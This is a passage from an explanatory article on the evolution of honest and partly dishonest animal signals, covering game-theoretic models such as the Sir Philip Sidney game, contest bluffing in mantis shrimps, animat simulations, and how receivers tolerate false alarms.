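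The simulation cannot show what keeps signals honest, because its agents had no hidden state to report truthfully or falsely. It does show that a costly signal is not necessarily honest. According to the study, the handicap principle and related accounts remain plausible where displays track stable differences between individuals. Where signals work as they do in the simulation, a signal's cost should be only weakly linked to its sender's quality, and successful signals should lose their value soon after others imitate them.

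## Does evolution reach full honesty or settle on partial honesty?

When a sender loses more by lying than it gains, an honest population stays honest, but a population that isn't already honest may not become so. In most of the standard games, a population that sends no signals is also stable. Populations that do start signalling often end up only partly honest, with some senders bluffing and some receivers ignoring the signal.

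### Why silence is hard to leave

In the Sir Philip Sidney game with the same values as before, food is worth 0.8 to a needy child (*a*) and 0.3 to a healthy one (*b*), the parent loses 0.2 by giving it away (*d*), and relatedness *k* is 0.5. If one child in ten is needy, an uninformed parent keeps the food. As long as no parent would respond to a signal, a child can only lose by signalling, so the population stays silent.

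When no child signals, a parent's readiness to respond has no effect on its fitness, so this readiness can become more or less common by chance. A needy child gains by signalling once the share of parents that would respond exceeds *c*/(*a* − *kd*), where *c* is the cost of the signal. At a cost of 0.2, the lowest that deters healthy children from signalling in this example, that share is 29%. At a cost of 0.6, full honesty is still stable, but the share must exceed 86% before a needy child gains by signalling.

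In *Enhancing game theory with coevolutionary simulation models of honest signalling*, Harris and Bullock simulated Hurd's two-state game with 100 senders and 100 receivers, and found that signalling could start by chance. While nearly all senders were silent, the four receiver strategies scored about the same, so Believers sometimes became more common by luck. Honest senders and Bluffers then both gained by signalling. Honest senders gave Believers an edge over other receivers, and Bluffers exploited the growing number of Believers.

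In 2010, Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman ran the Sir Philip Sidney game under replicator dynamics from random starting populations. Where interests conflicted and full honesty was stable, populations reached full honesty less often than they reached an outcome without communication. In some cases fewer than 20% of starting populations became honest. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman object that the usual explanation of honesty, signal cost, explains why honesty lasts but makes it hard to see how honesty began.

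Evolution can fail to reach full honesty even when signaller and receiver have identical interests. Searcy and Nowicki had written that honest signalling "would be expected" between such animals. Huttegger and Zollman reply with results from a game in which signals are free and both parties gain equally when the receiver acts correctly. With two equally likely states, virtually every starting population evolved a perfect code. With three, 5% settled on a code that conveyed only part of the information. When there were two states and one was nine times as likely as the other, many populations never developed a working code. A receiver in that last game is already right 90% of the time if it always acts as though the more likely state holds, so it has little to gain from signals.

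### A cycle of best replies

Now suppose that signalling costs only 0.1. A healthy child that signals successfully makes a net gain of 0.1, so full honesty is no longer stable. Kane and Zollman explain what happens instead as a cycle:

- When children signal only if they are needy, parents do best to feed those that signal.
- When parents feed every child that signals, healthy children do best to signal too.
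- When all children signal, the signal says nothing about need, and parents do best to keep the food.
- When parents keep the food, signalling is wasted. Children that signal only when needy waste less than those that always signal, so they become more common, and parents again gain by responding.

The cycle resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Neither player can safely stick to heads or tails, but if both mix the two in the right proportions, neither gains by changing. The hybrid equilibrium is the corresponding mixture of honest and bluffing children, and of responsive and unresponsive parents.

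We find it by looking for the point at which each side breaks even. A parent loses 0.2 by giving and counts half of the child's gain, so it breaks even if the child gains 0.4 on average. The average gain is 0.4 when 20% of signallers are needy, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. Needy children all signal and are 10% of all children, so healthy signallers must be another 40% of all children, or about 44% of healthy children.

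A healthy child gains 0.2 if its parent responds, after allowing for the parent's loss, and pays 0.1 whether or not it does. It therefore breaks even when parents respond to half of all signals. A needy child gains 0.7 from a response, so it always signals. In general, if *m* is the proportion of children that are needy,

share of healthy children that bluff = *m*(*ka* − *d*) / [(1 − *m*)(*d* − *kb*)]

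share of signals that parents answer = *c* / (*b* − *kd*).

The cost of the signal appears only in the second formula, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 would not change how many children bluff, but parents would answer 75% of signals instead of 50%. Bluffing stops only when the cost passes 0.2 and full honesty becomes stable.

In the example, a child that signals has a 20% chance of being needy, compared with 10% for children overall, and a child that stays silent is certain to be healthy. The signals carry information, but parents who respond to them only break even, so this is a borderline case of honesty. The table compares average inclusive fitness in the three outcomes.

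| Outcome | Child | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, parents keep the food | 1.150 | 1.325 |
| Hybrid, signal costs 0.1 | 1.175 | 1.300 |
| Full honesty, signal costs 0.2 | 1.200 | 1.335 |

Parents do worse in the hybrid than in silence because half of all children now bear the cost of signalling, and parents share that loss through kinship. Scientific American reported that a 2013 paper by Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Huttegger used partial honesty to explain how low-cost signals can be stable and how signalling could evolve if it leaves both parties worse off. In this example, partial honesty solves the first problem but only partly solves the second, because the child gains but the parent still loses.

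Under replicator dynamics, if a population starts near the hybrid equilibrium, the shares of bluffing children and responsive parents circle it indefinitely without settling on it. Children that never signal die out near the equilibrium because their average payoff is 1.150, compared with 1.175 for the other children.

Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger showed that several other games with a partial conflict of interest have hybrid equilibria. Elliott Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found one in the economist Michael Spence's model of education. Schooling in this model does not make workers more productive, but it costs able workers half as much as others, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability. Wagner used replicator dynamics and a rule by which a few individuals at a time switch to the strategy that currently works best. More starting populations led to partial honesty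 than to full honesty under both, at every cost he tried. Under the second rule, populations near the hybrid equilibrium converge on it instead of circling it.

### Cheap and costly signals in competition

Huttegger and Zollman had compared honest and hybrid outcomes for only a few sets of parameter values. Kane and Zollman extended the comparison to the whole range by drawing 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game, with each parameter between 0 and 1. In every version, interests conflicted and full honesty was stable. For each game, they simulated 10,000 generations from each of 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations became honest. Honesty evolved most often when signalling reduced a child's chance of survival by only slightly more than the minimum needed to deter healthy children from signalling.

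They repeated the simulations with 1,000 games in which the signal's cost was too low for full honesty but a hybrid equilibrium existed. They allowed 50,000 generations because populations change slowly near a hybrid equilibrium. Populations reached partial honesty in these games considerably more often than full honesty in the others. Partial honesty evolved most readily when the cost was low but not close to zero. As the cost approaches zero, so does the share of signals that parents answer, which makes the hybrid hard to distinguish from an outcome in which parents never respond.

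These two experiments compared different populations playing different games. To let the outcomes compete directly, Kane and Zollman gave children two signals, one costly enough to support full honesty and one not. In the example, these might cost 0.25 and 0.1 respectively. The researchers again drew 1,000 games, evolved each from 1,000 starting populations for 50,000 generations, and recorded where the populations ended up.

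The hybrid outcome was more likely than full honesty in the vast majority of games. Full honesty was more likely only when the costly signal had a very low cost and the cheap one had almost none. The two-signal game also has another hybrid equilibrium, in which needy children use both signals and some healthy children use the cheap one. Kane and Zollman dismiss it as an evolutionary outcome because it requires values to match exactly. In the example, if the cheap signal costs 0.1, the costly one must cost exactly 0.45.

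Kane and Zollman regard the game as a best case for the handicap principle because Maynard Smith devised it to illustrate that principle. The result is therefore strong evidence against expecting costly, fully honest signals in games of this type. Kane and Zollman point out that it would also explain why field studies often find low signal costs. But signals that are free for honest senders and costly for liars would explain those findings equally well, and they did not include such signals in the comparison.

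Their sampling also gives equal weight to every combination of values and every starting mixture, though these may not be equally likely in nature. The size of a basin of attraction depends on the rule by which a population changes. *Basins of Attraction*, a paper on learning in games, notes that small differences between learning rules can accumulate when a game includes misleading actions.

### Silent beginnings and chance events

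A random starting population already contains many children that signal and many parents that respond. In *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*, Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack instead started with populations in which 97% of children never signalled and 97% of parents never gave. They drew a million random games for each type of equilibrium and ran each game for 1,000 generations. Populations reached full honesty in 0.27% of the games that allowed it, and a hybrid equilibrium in 1.29% of the games that allowed one.

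On these figures, partial honesty is still about five times as likely as full honesty, but silence is far more likely than either. The figures may be too low, since the runs lasted 1,000 generations, a fiftieth as long as Kane and Zollman's. Populations more often evolved a reversed code (6.28%), in which children signal when they are healthy and parents feed the silent ones. That code can be stable only if a healthy child would rather its parent kept the food, so it does not show how honesty could evolve under conflict.

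Kane and Zollman's equations are deterministic and leave out mutation. They cite work on a similar game in which adding mutation made hybrid equilibria more important, but chance could also move a population from the hybrid equilibrium to full honesty. No child uses the costly signal at the hybrid equilibrium, so parents' readiness to respond to it could spread by chance in a finite population. If the signal costs 0.25 in the example, needy children would do better to switch to it once about 71% of parents were ready to respond. Healthy children would not follow them, because a successful lie would gain them only 0.2.

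Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual agents in a discrete signalling game with the random variation that the equations omit. Populations still moved towards hybrid equilibria where these existed, but then swung widely around the predicted values. A biologist who sampled such a population once might find far more or far fewer bluffers than the theory predicts. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that the swings could help researchers recognise a hybrid equilibrium in nature. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger warned that a hybrid equilibrium can look like full honesty with some noise, and advised looking for consistent variation among signallers in how they signal and among receivers in how they respond.

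A simulation can miss a hybrid equilibrium because of its selection method. Harrington and colleagues also evolved populations of 100 and 1,000 by tournament selection, which draws small groups at random and copies the best scorer in each. These populations reproduced full honesty fairly well but not the hybrid's cycles. Earlier work had shown that this kind of selection cannot hold a population at a stable mixture of strategies, probably because a tournament rewards a narrow win as much as a wide one, so the population overshoots the mixture.

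Bullock's early simulation used tournaments too, and Harrington and colleagues suspected that its fluctuating mixtures of Honest and Bluffer came from placing agents on a grid. However, Harris and Bullock saw a similar mixture without a grid when they paired senders and receivers at random. They describe it as a passing state that nevertheless occurred often, so it was not a true hybrid equilibrium. Receivers in their game lost nothing by believing signals, even if every sender bluffed, so they had little reason to stop responding.

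Számadó and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Hannah Rubin and others in which human players with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals.

### When larger signals have the advantage

All of these games have a few distinct states and signals. Kane and Zollman note that little is known about whether anything like a hybrid equilibrium exists when need and signals vary continuously. Bullock's simulation of Grafen's model varies both continuously. *A continuous evolutionary simulation model of the attainability of honest signalling equilibria* reports that honest equilibria existed without extravagant signals. Relatively few starting populations led to them, so full honesty was hard to reach in this model too.

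Kane and Zollman found that lower costs make honesty easier to reach. Bullock's (2011) *An evolutionary advantage for extravagant honesty* seems to conflict with this. His model gave senders two channels that could both support honest signalling, and evolution favoured the one with the larger advertisements. Wagner's results agree with Kane and Zollman's. He compared two levels of schooling that both supported full honesty, and more populations settled on the less costly one.

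The results differ partly because Kane and Zollman's low-cost signal beat the high-cost one by supporting partial honesty, whereas Bullock compared two channels that could both be fully honest. This does not explain why a lower cost also helped when Kane and Zollman studied honest signals alone.

Models probably reach different answers partly because they treat the cost of a signal differently. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a signal has no size apart from its cost, which is the same for every child. Raising that cost to deter healthy children raises it equally for needy ones. In models like Grafen's, the cost also depends on the sender's quality, so a male that makes a large advertisement need not bear a high cost.

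A graded signal can also begin small. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child suffers the full fitness loss the first time it signals, when few parents respond. A male that can increase its advertising in small steps needs only a slightly better response to make up for each step, so signalling can start even if its final level is high. Larger advertisements may also make differences between males easier for females to detect. If these explanations are right, Bullock's result shows an advantage for large signals rather than for wasteful ones.

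### Honest on average

Well before these simulations, Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen argued in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) that signals need to be honest only on average. They proved that if signallers use several strategies at equilibrium, some signallers can be dishonest and receivers will still respond. They concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

Such an arrangement can serve receivers better than a hybrid equilibrium. Suppose that signalling costs most children in the example 0.25, but costs one healthy child in twenty only 0.05. Those few always bluff, and no other healthy child does. About 69% of signals then come from needy children, far above the 20% at which a parent breaks even, so parents gain by responding every time. The bluffers also gain, but their numbers stay limited because signalling costs other healthy children more. Theorists have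 also found stable mixtures of honest and dishonest signals in models of animal fights, where opponents have much less reason to cooperate than a parent and its child.

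## Do threats and bluffs in simulated contests carry information?

Mantis shrimps compete for cavities in coral reefs. A threatening shrimp lifts its head and spreads the limbs it strikes with, and its rival often leaves without a fight. Just after moulting, a mantis shrimp is too soft to strike hard and would probably die in a fight. But according to the University of Rochester, mantis shrimps rely on threats most at this time, and these bluffs often drive off opponents that could have won.

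Biologists agree that rivals can settle contests with signals that weak animals cannot produce, such as the deep croak of a large toad. The mantis shrimp's threat is harder to explain because any individual can make it, so by the usual reasoning, bluffs should spread until opponents ignore all threats.

Animals can also avoid fights without exchanging information. Noble illustrates this with Maynard Smith's hawk-dove game, in which two identical animals contest a resource worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury, which lowers its fitness by 4. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Two hawks average −1 each and two doves average 1 each, while a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. In the stable population, animals play hawk half the time, so only a quarter of contests end in a fight. The doves' displays reveal nothing about strength,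 because the animals are equally strong.

### When a weak animal should admit its weakness

In 1985 Magnus Enquist used a game model to argue that animals could honestly signal their strength even if the signals took no effort to produce. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, describes a version of this game in which half the animals are strong and half are weak. Each knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Each sends one of two effortless signals, "strong" or "weak". After seeing the other's signal, it flees, attacks at once, or waits and attacks only if the opponent stays.

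In the honest population, an animal attacks at once if its opponent signals equal strength and flees if the opponent signals greater strength. A strong animal that sees the weak signal waits, which gives its opponent time to leave unharmed. A weak animal that signals strength loses this protection, because strong opponents attack it at once and injure it even if it tries to flee.

Let *V* be the value of the resource, *C* the cost to each animal of a fight between equals, and *D* the cost to a weak animal when a strong one attacks it. An honest weak animal averages *V*/2 − *C* against other weak animals and gets nothing against strong ones. A bluffer gets *V* from weak opponents, which flee, and loses *D* to strong ones. Honesty is better for weak animals if

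*D* > *V*/2 + *C*.

Hurd adds that *V*/2 must exceed *C*, so that a fight between equals is worth having.

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 3, honest weak animals average 1 point per contest. If *D* is 9, a bluffer averages 0.5, so honesty is stable. If *D* is 7, the bluffer averages 1.5 and can invade.

Hurd also found that making the "strong" signal costly can reverse the signals' meanings. A strong animal can beat a weak one anyway, so a successful threat only saves it the cost of that fight. It threatens every opponent but only half are weak, so threatening is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as fighting a weak opponent. If it costs more, strong animals do better to use the free signal. Within certain limits, weak animals then use the costly signal to admit honestly that they are weak, the opposite of what one would expect from the handicap principle.

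Peter Caryl argued in 1987 that Enquist's condition was implausible. Noble explains that a weak animal that finds itself outmatched can usually escape with minor injuries, while a fight between equals is likely to be long and dangerous. *D* would then be smaller than *C*, so the condition could not hold. Enquist's game avoids this by making the first attack harmful whether or not the victim flees. That may be reasonable for some small contests, such as Hurd's example of birds competing for a few seeds at a feeder, where a single fast peck can determine whether a bird gains or loses.

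If the condition fails, threats can still be partly honest. In 2000 Szabolcs Számadó showed that honest and cheating weak animals can coexist in Enquist's game. In the example with *D* at 7, suppose that two bluffers who meet both retreat, and that each has an even chance of getting the resource. Honest and bluffing weak animals then do equally well when a third of weak animals bluff. If more bluffed, there would be fewer honest weak animals to frighten away, and bluffing would do worse than honesty. At that proportion, three-quarters of the animals that signal strength really are strong, so the signal still carries information.

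This calculation depends on which strategies the animals are allowed to use. Bluffers that stood their ground against other bluffers would do better than bluffers that retreat, and they would lose no more to strong opponents, whose attack no bluffer can avoid. Later simulations of Enquist's game gave conflicting results partly because they started with different sets of strategies. Populations that started with eight selected strategies often evolved a mixture of honesty and cheating, but those that started with a random selection from all possible strategies mostly evolved no signalling.

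### Threats among foraging animats

Enquist also argued that animals could honestly signal their intention to attack, a more controversial idea than honest signalling of strength. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, reports that biologists still disagree about whether such signals can be stable. A less motivated animal could discourage opponents by exaggerating its motivation, but a highly motivated opponent might then attack it.

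De Bourcier and Wheeler also used a simulation to study intent in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (1995). Thirty animats, simulated animals that sense and act in their environment, started on a flat plane with 1,200 particles of food, each worth 45 units of energy. Animats used up energy by living, moving and signalling. Two animats that touched were fighting, and each lost 100 units per time step. An animat died if it ran out of energy and produced one offspring when it reached 1,000 units. The program did not score the animats, so a strategy spread only if its users found enough food and avoided enough fights to reproduce.

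At each step, an animat moved in one of 36 directions, chosen at random with weighted odds. It was more likely to move towards food when hungry, towards other animats when aggressive, and away from animats that sent it strong threats. Moving towards another animat raised its aggression by a tenth, and any other move lowered it by a hundredth.

Whenever an animat saw another, it signalled its level of aggression. A gene determined how much each animat exaggerated, from 0 to 100%, and the first animats had random versions of this gene. De Bourcier and Wheeler divided the animats into four groups according to how much they exaggerated and tracked each group's total energy for 16,000 time steps.

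The cost of signalling was initially 0.002 units of energy per unit of aggression signalled. At the starting aggression level of 100, an animat would lose 0.2 units of energy by signalling honestly and 0.4 by exaggerating fully. Animats that exaggerated by 75–100% were by far the most successful group in every run. More honest types reappeared through mutation but never became established again.

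At a cost of 0.2, the same animat would lose 20 units by signalling honestly and 40 by exaggerating fully, nearly as much as a particle of food supplied. The two groups that exaggerated by less than 50% now did best, although some exaggeration was still beneficial. When de Bourcier and Wheeler raised the cost much further to try to enforce greater honesty, the whole population died out.

They concluded that the general logic of the handicap principle could apply where many animals signal to one another at once. But the most honest signal their animats could send also carried the smallest penalty, because the gene did not let the animats understate their aggression. A heavy penalty might therefore have favoured small signals whether or not they were accurate.

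### When responses to threats evolve too

In a second experiment, de Bourcier and Wheeler let animats signal anything from nothing to twice their actual aggression. A second gene set the weight an animat gave to the threats it received. A weight of 0 meant ignoring them, 1 meant taking them at face value, and 2 meant doubling them. The runs lasted 64,000 time steps.

When signalling carried little penalty, senders again exaggerated heavily for most of the run. The most successful receivers amplified these threats rather than discounting them, giving them a weight between 1.5 and 2. At the extreme, an animat would have responded as if its opponent were four times as aggressive as it really was.

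De Bourcier and Wheeler attribute this to the animats having no other information about their opponents. An animat that ignored threats would act only on its own aggression and risk more fights. The population sometimes shifted towards milder exaggeration and receivers that gave threats less weight. These receivers advanced more often, which raised their aggression and so made their signals larger, and other animats retreated from them. This advantage disappeared once most of the population behaved the same way, and the stronger exaggeration returned.

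The threats may also have carried information despite being exaggerated. If every animat doubles its signal, one with an aggression of 150 signals 300 and one with 100 signals 200, so receivers can still tell which is more aggressive. Exaggeration destroys information only if senders exaggerate by different amounts, or if calm animats can threaten as strongly as aggressive ones. De Bourcier and Wheeler recorded which strategies prospered but did not measure how well the signals predicted attacks.

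A later model illustrates how exaggeration can persist without making a signal useless. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) models contests with up to three stages: display, low-risk physical contact and fighting. In one version, a male's fighting ability depended only on his body size, but a display such as raised fur made him seem larger. His opponent perceived his fighting ability as (1 + *S*)*B*, where *B* was his body size and *S* was his signal.

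Males in this model decided whether to continue a contest by comparing their own perceived ability with their opponent's. If both exaggerated by the same factor, the comparison gave the same result as it would have without exaggeration. A male that exaggerated less than his rivals would seem smaller than he was, so the display evolved well beyond the size that would have been best without contests. Dashtbali and colleagues point out that receivers could not ignore the exaggeration without losing real information about body size.

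When de Bourcier and Wheeler made signals take a lot of energy in their second experiment, the most successful senders signalled less than half of their actual aggression, while the most successful receivers still gave signals a weight between 1.5 and 2. If a sender halves its signal and the receiver doubles it, the response is the same as for an accurate signal given a weight of 1, but the sender uses half as much energy. Understatement did not lead to more fights. Some animats with larger signals also did well, presumably because receivers were so responsive.

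This result supports the suspicion that cost favoured small signals in the first experiment. Once animats could understate their aggression, high costs no longer made their signals literally accurate. Receivers compensated for the understatement, so the signals could still be honest in the sense that receivers could infer aggression from them.

### Contestants that see only movements

Both of these experiments gave the animats a signal and a built-in tendency to retreat from it. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble instead asked whether signals would evolve from intention movements. These are movements an animal has to make before it acts, such as baring its teeth in Krebs and Dawkins's account of threats.

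Two animats competed for a resource worth 100 points. Both started halfway along a scale from fleeing to attacking and needed at least four time steps to reach either end. An animat that reached the fleeing end gave up the resource. One that reached the attacking end injured its opponent at every step by an amount equal to its fighting ability, which the program drew at random for each contest, usually from the range 5 to 15. An animat that lost more than 200 points was beaten. An animat that hovered just short of an attack, which could have served as a threat, lost less than 1 point per step by doing so.

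Each animat was controlled by a small neural network that received the animat's own fighting ability, both contestants' positions on the scale and a random number. Noble compared these animats with two control groups. Animats in the blind group could not see their opponent's position, so they could not communicate. Animats in the other group could see their opponent's true fighting ability as well as its position, as if opponents exchanged signals that could not be faked. He ran each condition 10 times for 5,000 generations and analysed the last 1,000.

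Reliable signalling did not evolve. Animats that could see only their opponent's movements fought to the finish in 24.5% of contests, a rate not significantly different from the blind group's. Fights were relatively rare among animats that knew their opponent's ability. Noble also tested whether animats that saw only movements treated strong and weak opponents differently. Early in the contest, the opponent's strength explained less than 1% of the variation in an animat's position.

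In the version of the experiment in his thesis, Noble did find that animats that could see their opponents fought significantly less often than blind ones, in 28.0% of contests compared with 43.5%. If the sighted animats had been judging each other's strength, their remaining fights should have been mostly between well-matched opponents. But only 37.0% of those fights were between animats whose abilities differed by less than two points, compared with 36.1% in the blind group and the 36% expected from random pairing.

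He then gave blind animats a separate channel through which they could evolve arbitrary signals, but they did no better than blind animats without it. He concluded that seeing an opponent's movements was useful in itself, without any signalling. Giving sighted animats the extra channel, or a memory of their opponent's first move, did not help either.

Weak animats sometimes appeared to bluff. In a typical run in Noble's original paper, the weakest opened with an aggressive move about a third of the time, and they sometimes won the resource. But weaker animats won about as often in the blind group, where opponents could not have seen a bluff, so a win by a weak animat is poor evidence that its threat deceived its opponent.

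In some runs every animat had an ability of either 5 or 15. In the thesis version of these runs, strong animats almost always opened aggressively while weak ones usually made a more neutral move, so an opponent could have learned something about an animat's strength from its first move. Noble did not count this as signalling because blind animats moved in much the same way. The moves were cues that could reveal strength even though the animats did not make them for that purpose.

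### Why the simulations disagree

Wheeler and de Bourcier (1995) reported in *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor* that higher costs made threats more honest in a similar world of foraging animats. Noble concluded that this result does not generalise to his contests. The two simulations differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats always sent a signal proportional to their aggression. The proportion could evolve, but a calm animat could match a furious one's threat only by exaggerating more. Noble's animats could make any movement regardless of their strength, but the same movements also determined whether they fought or fled, so a weak animat that revealed its weakness by backing away was already starting to lose the resource.

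The foraging animats also had more to lose by threatening, since one large threat could use up a substantial part of a meal. In Noble's contests, ten steps of threatening used up less than 10 points for a chance at 100, which did little to deter bluffing.

Receivers also needed signals for different purposes. A foraging animat could judge another's aggression only from its signal, but Noble's animats could see an opponent preparing to attack, so they needed signals only to learn about its strength. Opponents in his contests also shared fewer interests, because only one could have the resource, whereas two foraging animats could both gain by avoiding a fight and eating elsewhere.

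Noble took his results as evidence against Enquist's prediction and suggested that Enquist's condition had not been met because weak animats could flee before a strong opponent hurt them. His settings also made the condition almost impossible to meet. Two weak animats that fought to the finish would each lose about 200 points, so honesty would have required a strong opponent to inflict a loss of about 250, but a contest ended as soon as either animat had lost more than 200. The simulation therefore casts doubt on how often Enquist's condition would hold, but it does not show what happens when the condition is met.

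Noble's simulation is also an imperfect test of the mantis shrimp's bluff. In 1995 Eldridge Adams, who had watched hundreds of mantis shrimp confrontations, and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons published a model in which bluffing is stable. A weak animal risks serious injury if its threat fails, but it gains more than a strong one if the threat works, because it would probably lose a fight. They predicted that the strongest and weakest animals would threaten but those in between would not. Noble did not see that pattern, but his contestants met on equal terms, whereas real mantis shrimps often fight over a cavity that one of them already occupies.

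## When do receivers stop believing signals?

Shrikes warn one another of predators with alarm calls, but The New York Times (2006) reports that they sometimes also give false alarms, which scare other shrikes away from food. A shrike that believes a false alarm loses a meal, but one that ignored every alarm would get no warning of a real predator. Like the rival of a bluffing mantis shrimp, a shrike that hears an alarm may have no safe way to check whether it is true. Receivers should therefore tolerate some false signals, and stop responding only when false signals lower their fitness more than true ones raise it.

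### How many lies a receiver can tolerate

Suppose an important state, such as the presence of food or a predator, occurs with probability *p*. A receiver gains PR if it responds when the state holds, and loses CR whenever it responds. Senders always signal when the state holds, and a share *f* of them also signal when it does not.

A receiver then gets a true signal with probability *p*, and nets PR − CR by responding. It gets a false signal with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and loses CR by responding. Responding pays on average if

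*p*(PR − CR) > (1 − *p*)*f* CR,

or, rearranged,

*f* < *p*(PR − CR) / [(1 − *p*)CR].

If *p* is 0.2, PR is 3 and CR is 1, the limit is 0.4/0.8, or one half. Senders with nothing to report could lie half the time and receivers would still do well to respond. False signals would then outnumber true ones by two to one, because senders with nothing to report are four times as common as senders with something to report. Responding benefits receivers only when the share of signals that are true exceeds CR/PR, which is one third in this example.

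| Case | *p* | PR | CR | Limit on *f* | Share of signals that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Rarer event | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Smaller benefit | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Rare predator | 0.005 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Common event | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | none | 33%, always met |

In the fourth row, an animal should still flee when 98 alarms in 100 are false, because one escape from a predator makes up for many wasted flights. Sentry birds whose alarms are false about half the time are well within such a limit. Their flock does better to dive for cover as long as the benefit of escaping a real predator is more than twice the loss from a dive.

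The last row has no limit because *p*PR is greater than CR, so the receiver would gain by responding even without a signal. This is the blind optimism that Noble found. Such a receiver would still avoid some wasted trips if signals were honest, but it would keep responding however often signallers lied.

According to *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, signals should meet this standard on average at an evolutionary equilibrium. The formula does not show whether a population will stay within the limit, because the share of liars depends on how many receivers respond.

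### Past the limit

Suppose a response adds 4 to an honest sender's fitness and 2 to a liar's, and sending any signal subtracts 1. Honest signalling then raises fitness on average if more than a quarter of receivers respond, and lying does so if more than half respond.

When signallers lie more often than receivers can tolerate, receivers that ignore the signal become more common. Once fewer than half of receivers still respond, only honest signalling pays, so liars become rarer and receivers that believe the signal become more common again. Kane and Zollman's begging game shows this cycle.

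The share of responsive receivers can also fall too far. If it drops below a quarter while liars are still common, honest senders do better to keep quiet too, and signalling stops. This is even more likely if a response is worth the same to honest senders and liars. Both then stop benefiting from signalling at the same point, so there is no stage at which only honest senders benefit. That probably explains why communication broke down almost completely when Noble rewarded senders for every response. If signalling doesn't lower a sender's fitness, senders may keep doing it, but receivers will ignore the signals.

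Deception can do damage that lasts after the deceivers are gone. In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) simulated agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, some of which could deceive others by creating uncertainty or false perceptions. Even a very small group of deceivers that briefly invaded a much larger population could shift it strongly towards agents that always defect. Whether the deceivers themselves survived depended heavily on how much deceiving reduced their payoffs. These agents lost cooperation rather than a shared signal, but a population that has stopped signalling has a similar problem, because an honest sender that reappears in it has no receivers that will respond.

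In a population that never settles, signals can stay partly informative even when sender and receiver have completely opposed interests. Elliott Wagner showed this in 2012 using a game with free signals and payoffs like rock, paper, scissors. Under replicator dynamics, strategies kept changing chaotically, and the signals still carried some information.

Mutation destroyed the cycles that Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found, and it might change this result too. Huttegger and colleagues explain that replicator dynamics in signalling games are generally not "structurally stable", meaning that a small change to the equations, such as adding a little mutation, can produce a different kind of outcome.

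### Private codes and worn-out words

A population that has stopped believing one signal may adopt another. Van Baalen and Jansen (2003) modelled this with alarm calls, where animals have a common interest in avoiding predators but a caller may also gain by cheating. The outcome depended on how strong the temptation to cheat was:

- When it was low, the whole population used a single signal.
- When it was higher, cheats eroded the signal's credibility. An honest mutant with a different signal, "a private code", then did very well until cheats cracked that code too.
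- When it was too high, no honest communication lasted, and the population was left with a Tower of Babel of many signals.

In the middle case, the signals in use varied over time and from place to place, so no call had a fixed meaning. A new code starts with no liars, so the few animals that understand it can trust it completely. As more animals respond to it, imitators gain more, and *f* rises towards the limit again. The meaningless costly signals in the 2026 study of social dilemmas had a similar advantage only while they were rare.

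Van Baalen and Jansen compared their result to the green beard effect. In this hypothetical route to altruism, a gene gives its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and makes them help others that have it. A private code can direct help in the same way, but only until cheats acquire the code without being helpful.

A Babel of signals does not last when everyone gains from being understood. Huttegger and colleagues describe a proof that, in games of common interest, any resting point at which every strategy is present is unstable. A small imbalance in favour of one code gives its users an advantage, and the imbalance grows. The Babel that van Baalen and Jansen found therefore seems to result from the incentive to cheat rather than from having many signals available.

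A signal can also lose its value gradually. Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, simulated the evolution of simple languages and found that they carried less information the more the interests of speakers and listeners diverged. Speakers came to exaggerate, using words for intense states to describe milder ones. A listener can still learn something from a word used for both disasters and inconveniences, but can't tell from the word alone which has happened.

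In Krieger's model, the languages that evolved most often were typically the most informative ones that could be stable for the given conflict of interest. In work on the Sir Philip Sidney game, by contrast, many populations never reached the honest equilibrium available to them. Krieger's model included chance, which may have helped populations escape less informative languages.

### Receivers with untested weaknesses

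So far the receivers have either responded to a single signal or ignored it. Real nervous systems react to many sights and sounds, including ones they did not evolve to judge. To allow for this, Krakauer and Johnstone (1995), in *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, gave their simulated animals artificial neural networks. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Neural network model*, describes what appears to be the same design. In that design, three-layer networks produced and received signals with several dimensions. Senders varied in quality, and the receivers that found the best senders left the most offspring.

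A network that evolves to tell good senders from poor ones will also respond in some way to signals it has never received. Selection cannot correct these responses while no sender produces the signals, so some may be stronger than the response to a good sender. Krakauer and Johnstone call these responses hidden preferences, and a poor sender can exploit one if it happens to produce the right new signal.

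When signals were costly, receivers always obtained some honest information, but senders repeatedly exploited them. Receivers soon lost any preference that senders had begun to exploit, but selection and random drift kept producing new preferences. These results partly support both Krebs and Dawkins's view that senders can manipulate receivers that have yet to adapt and the view of Zahavi's followers that cost preserves some honesty.

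When signals were free, receivers quickly evolved to ignore them, and their hidden preferences also declined, leaving senders little to exploit. In this model, senders could keep deceiving receivers only because enough signals were honest to make receivers pay attention.

### Lies told to a mixed audience

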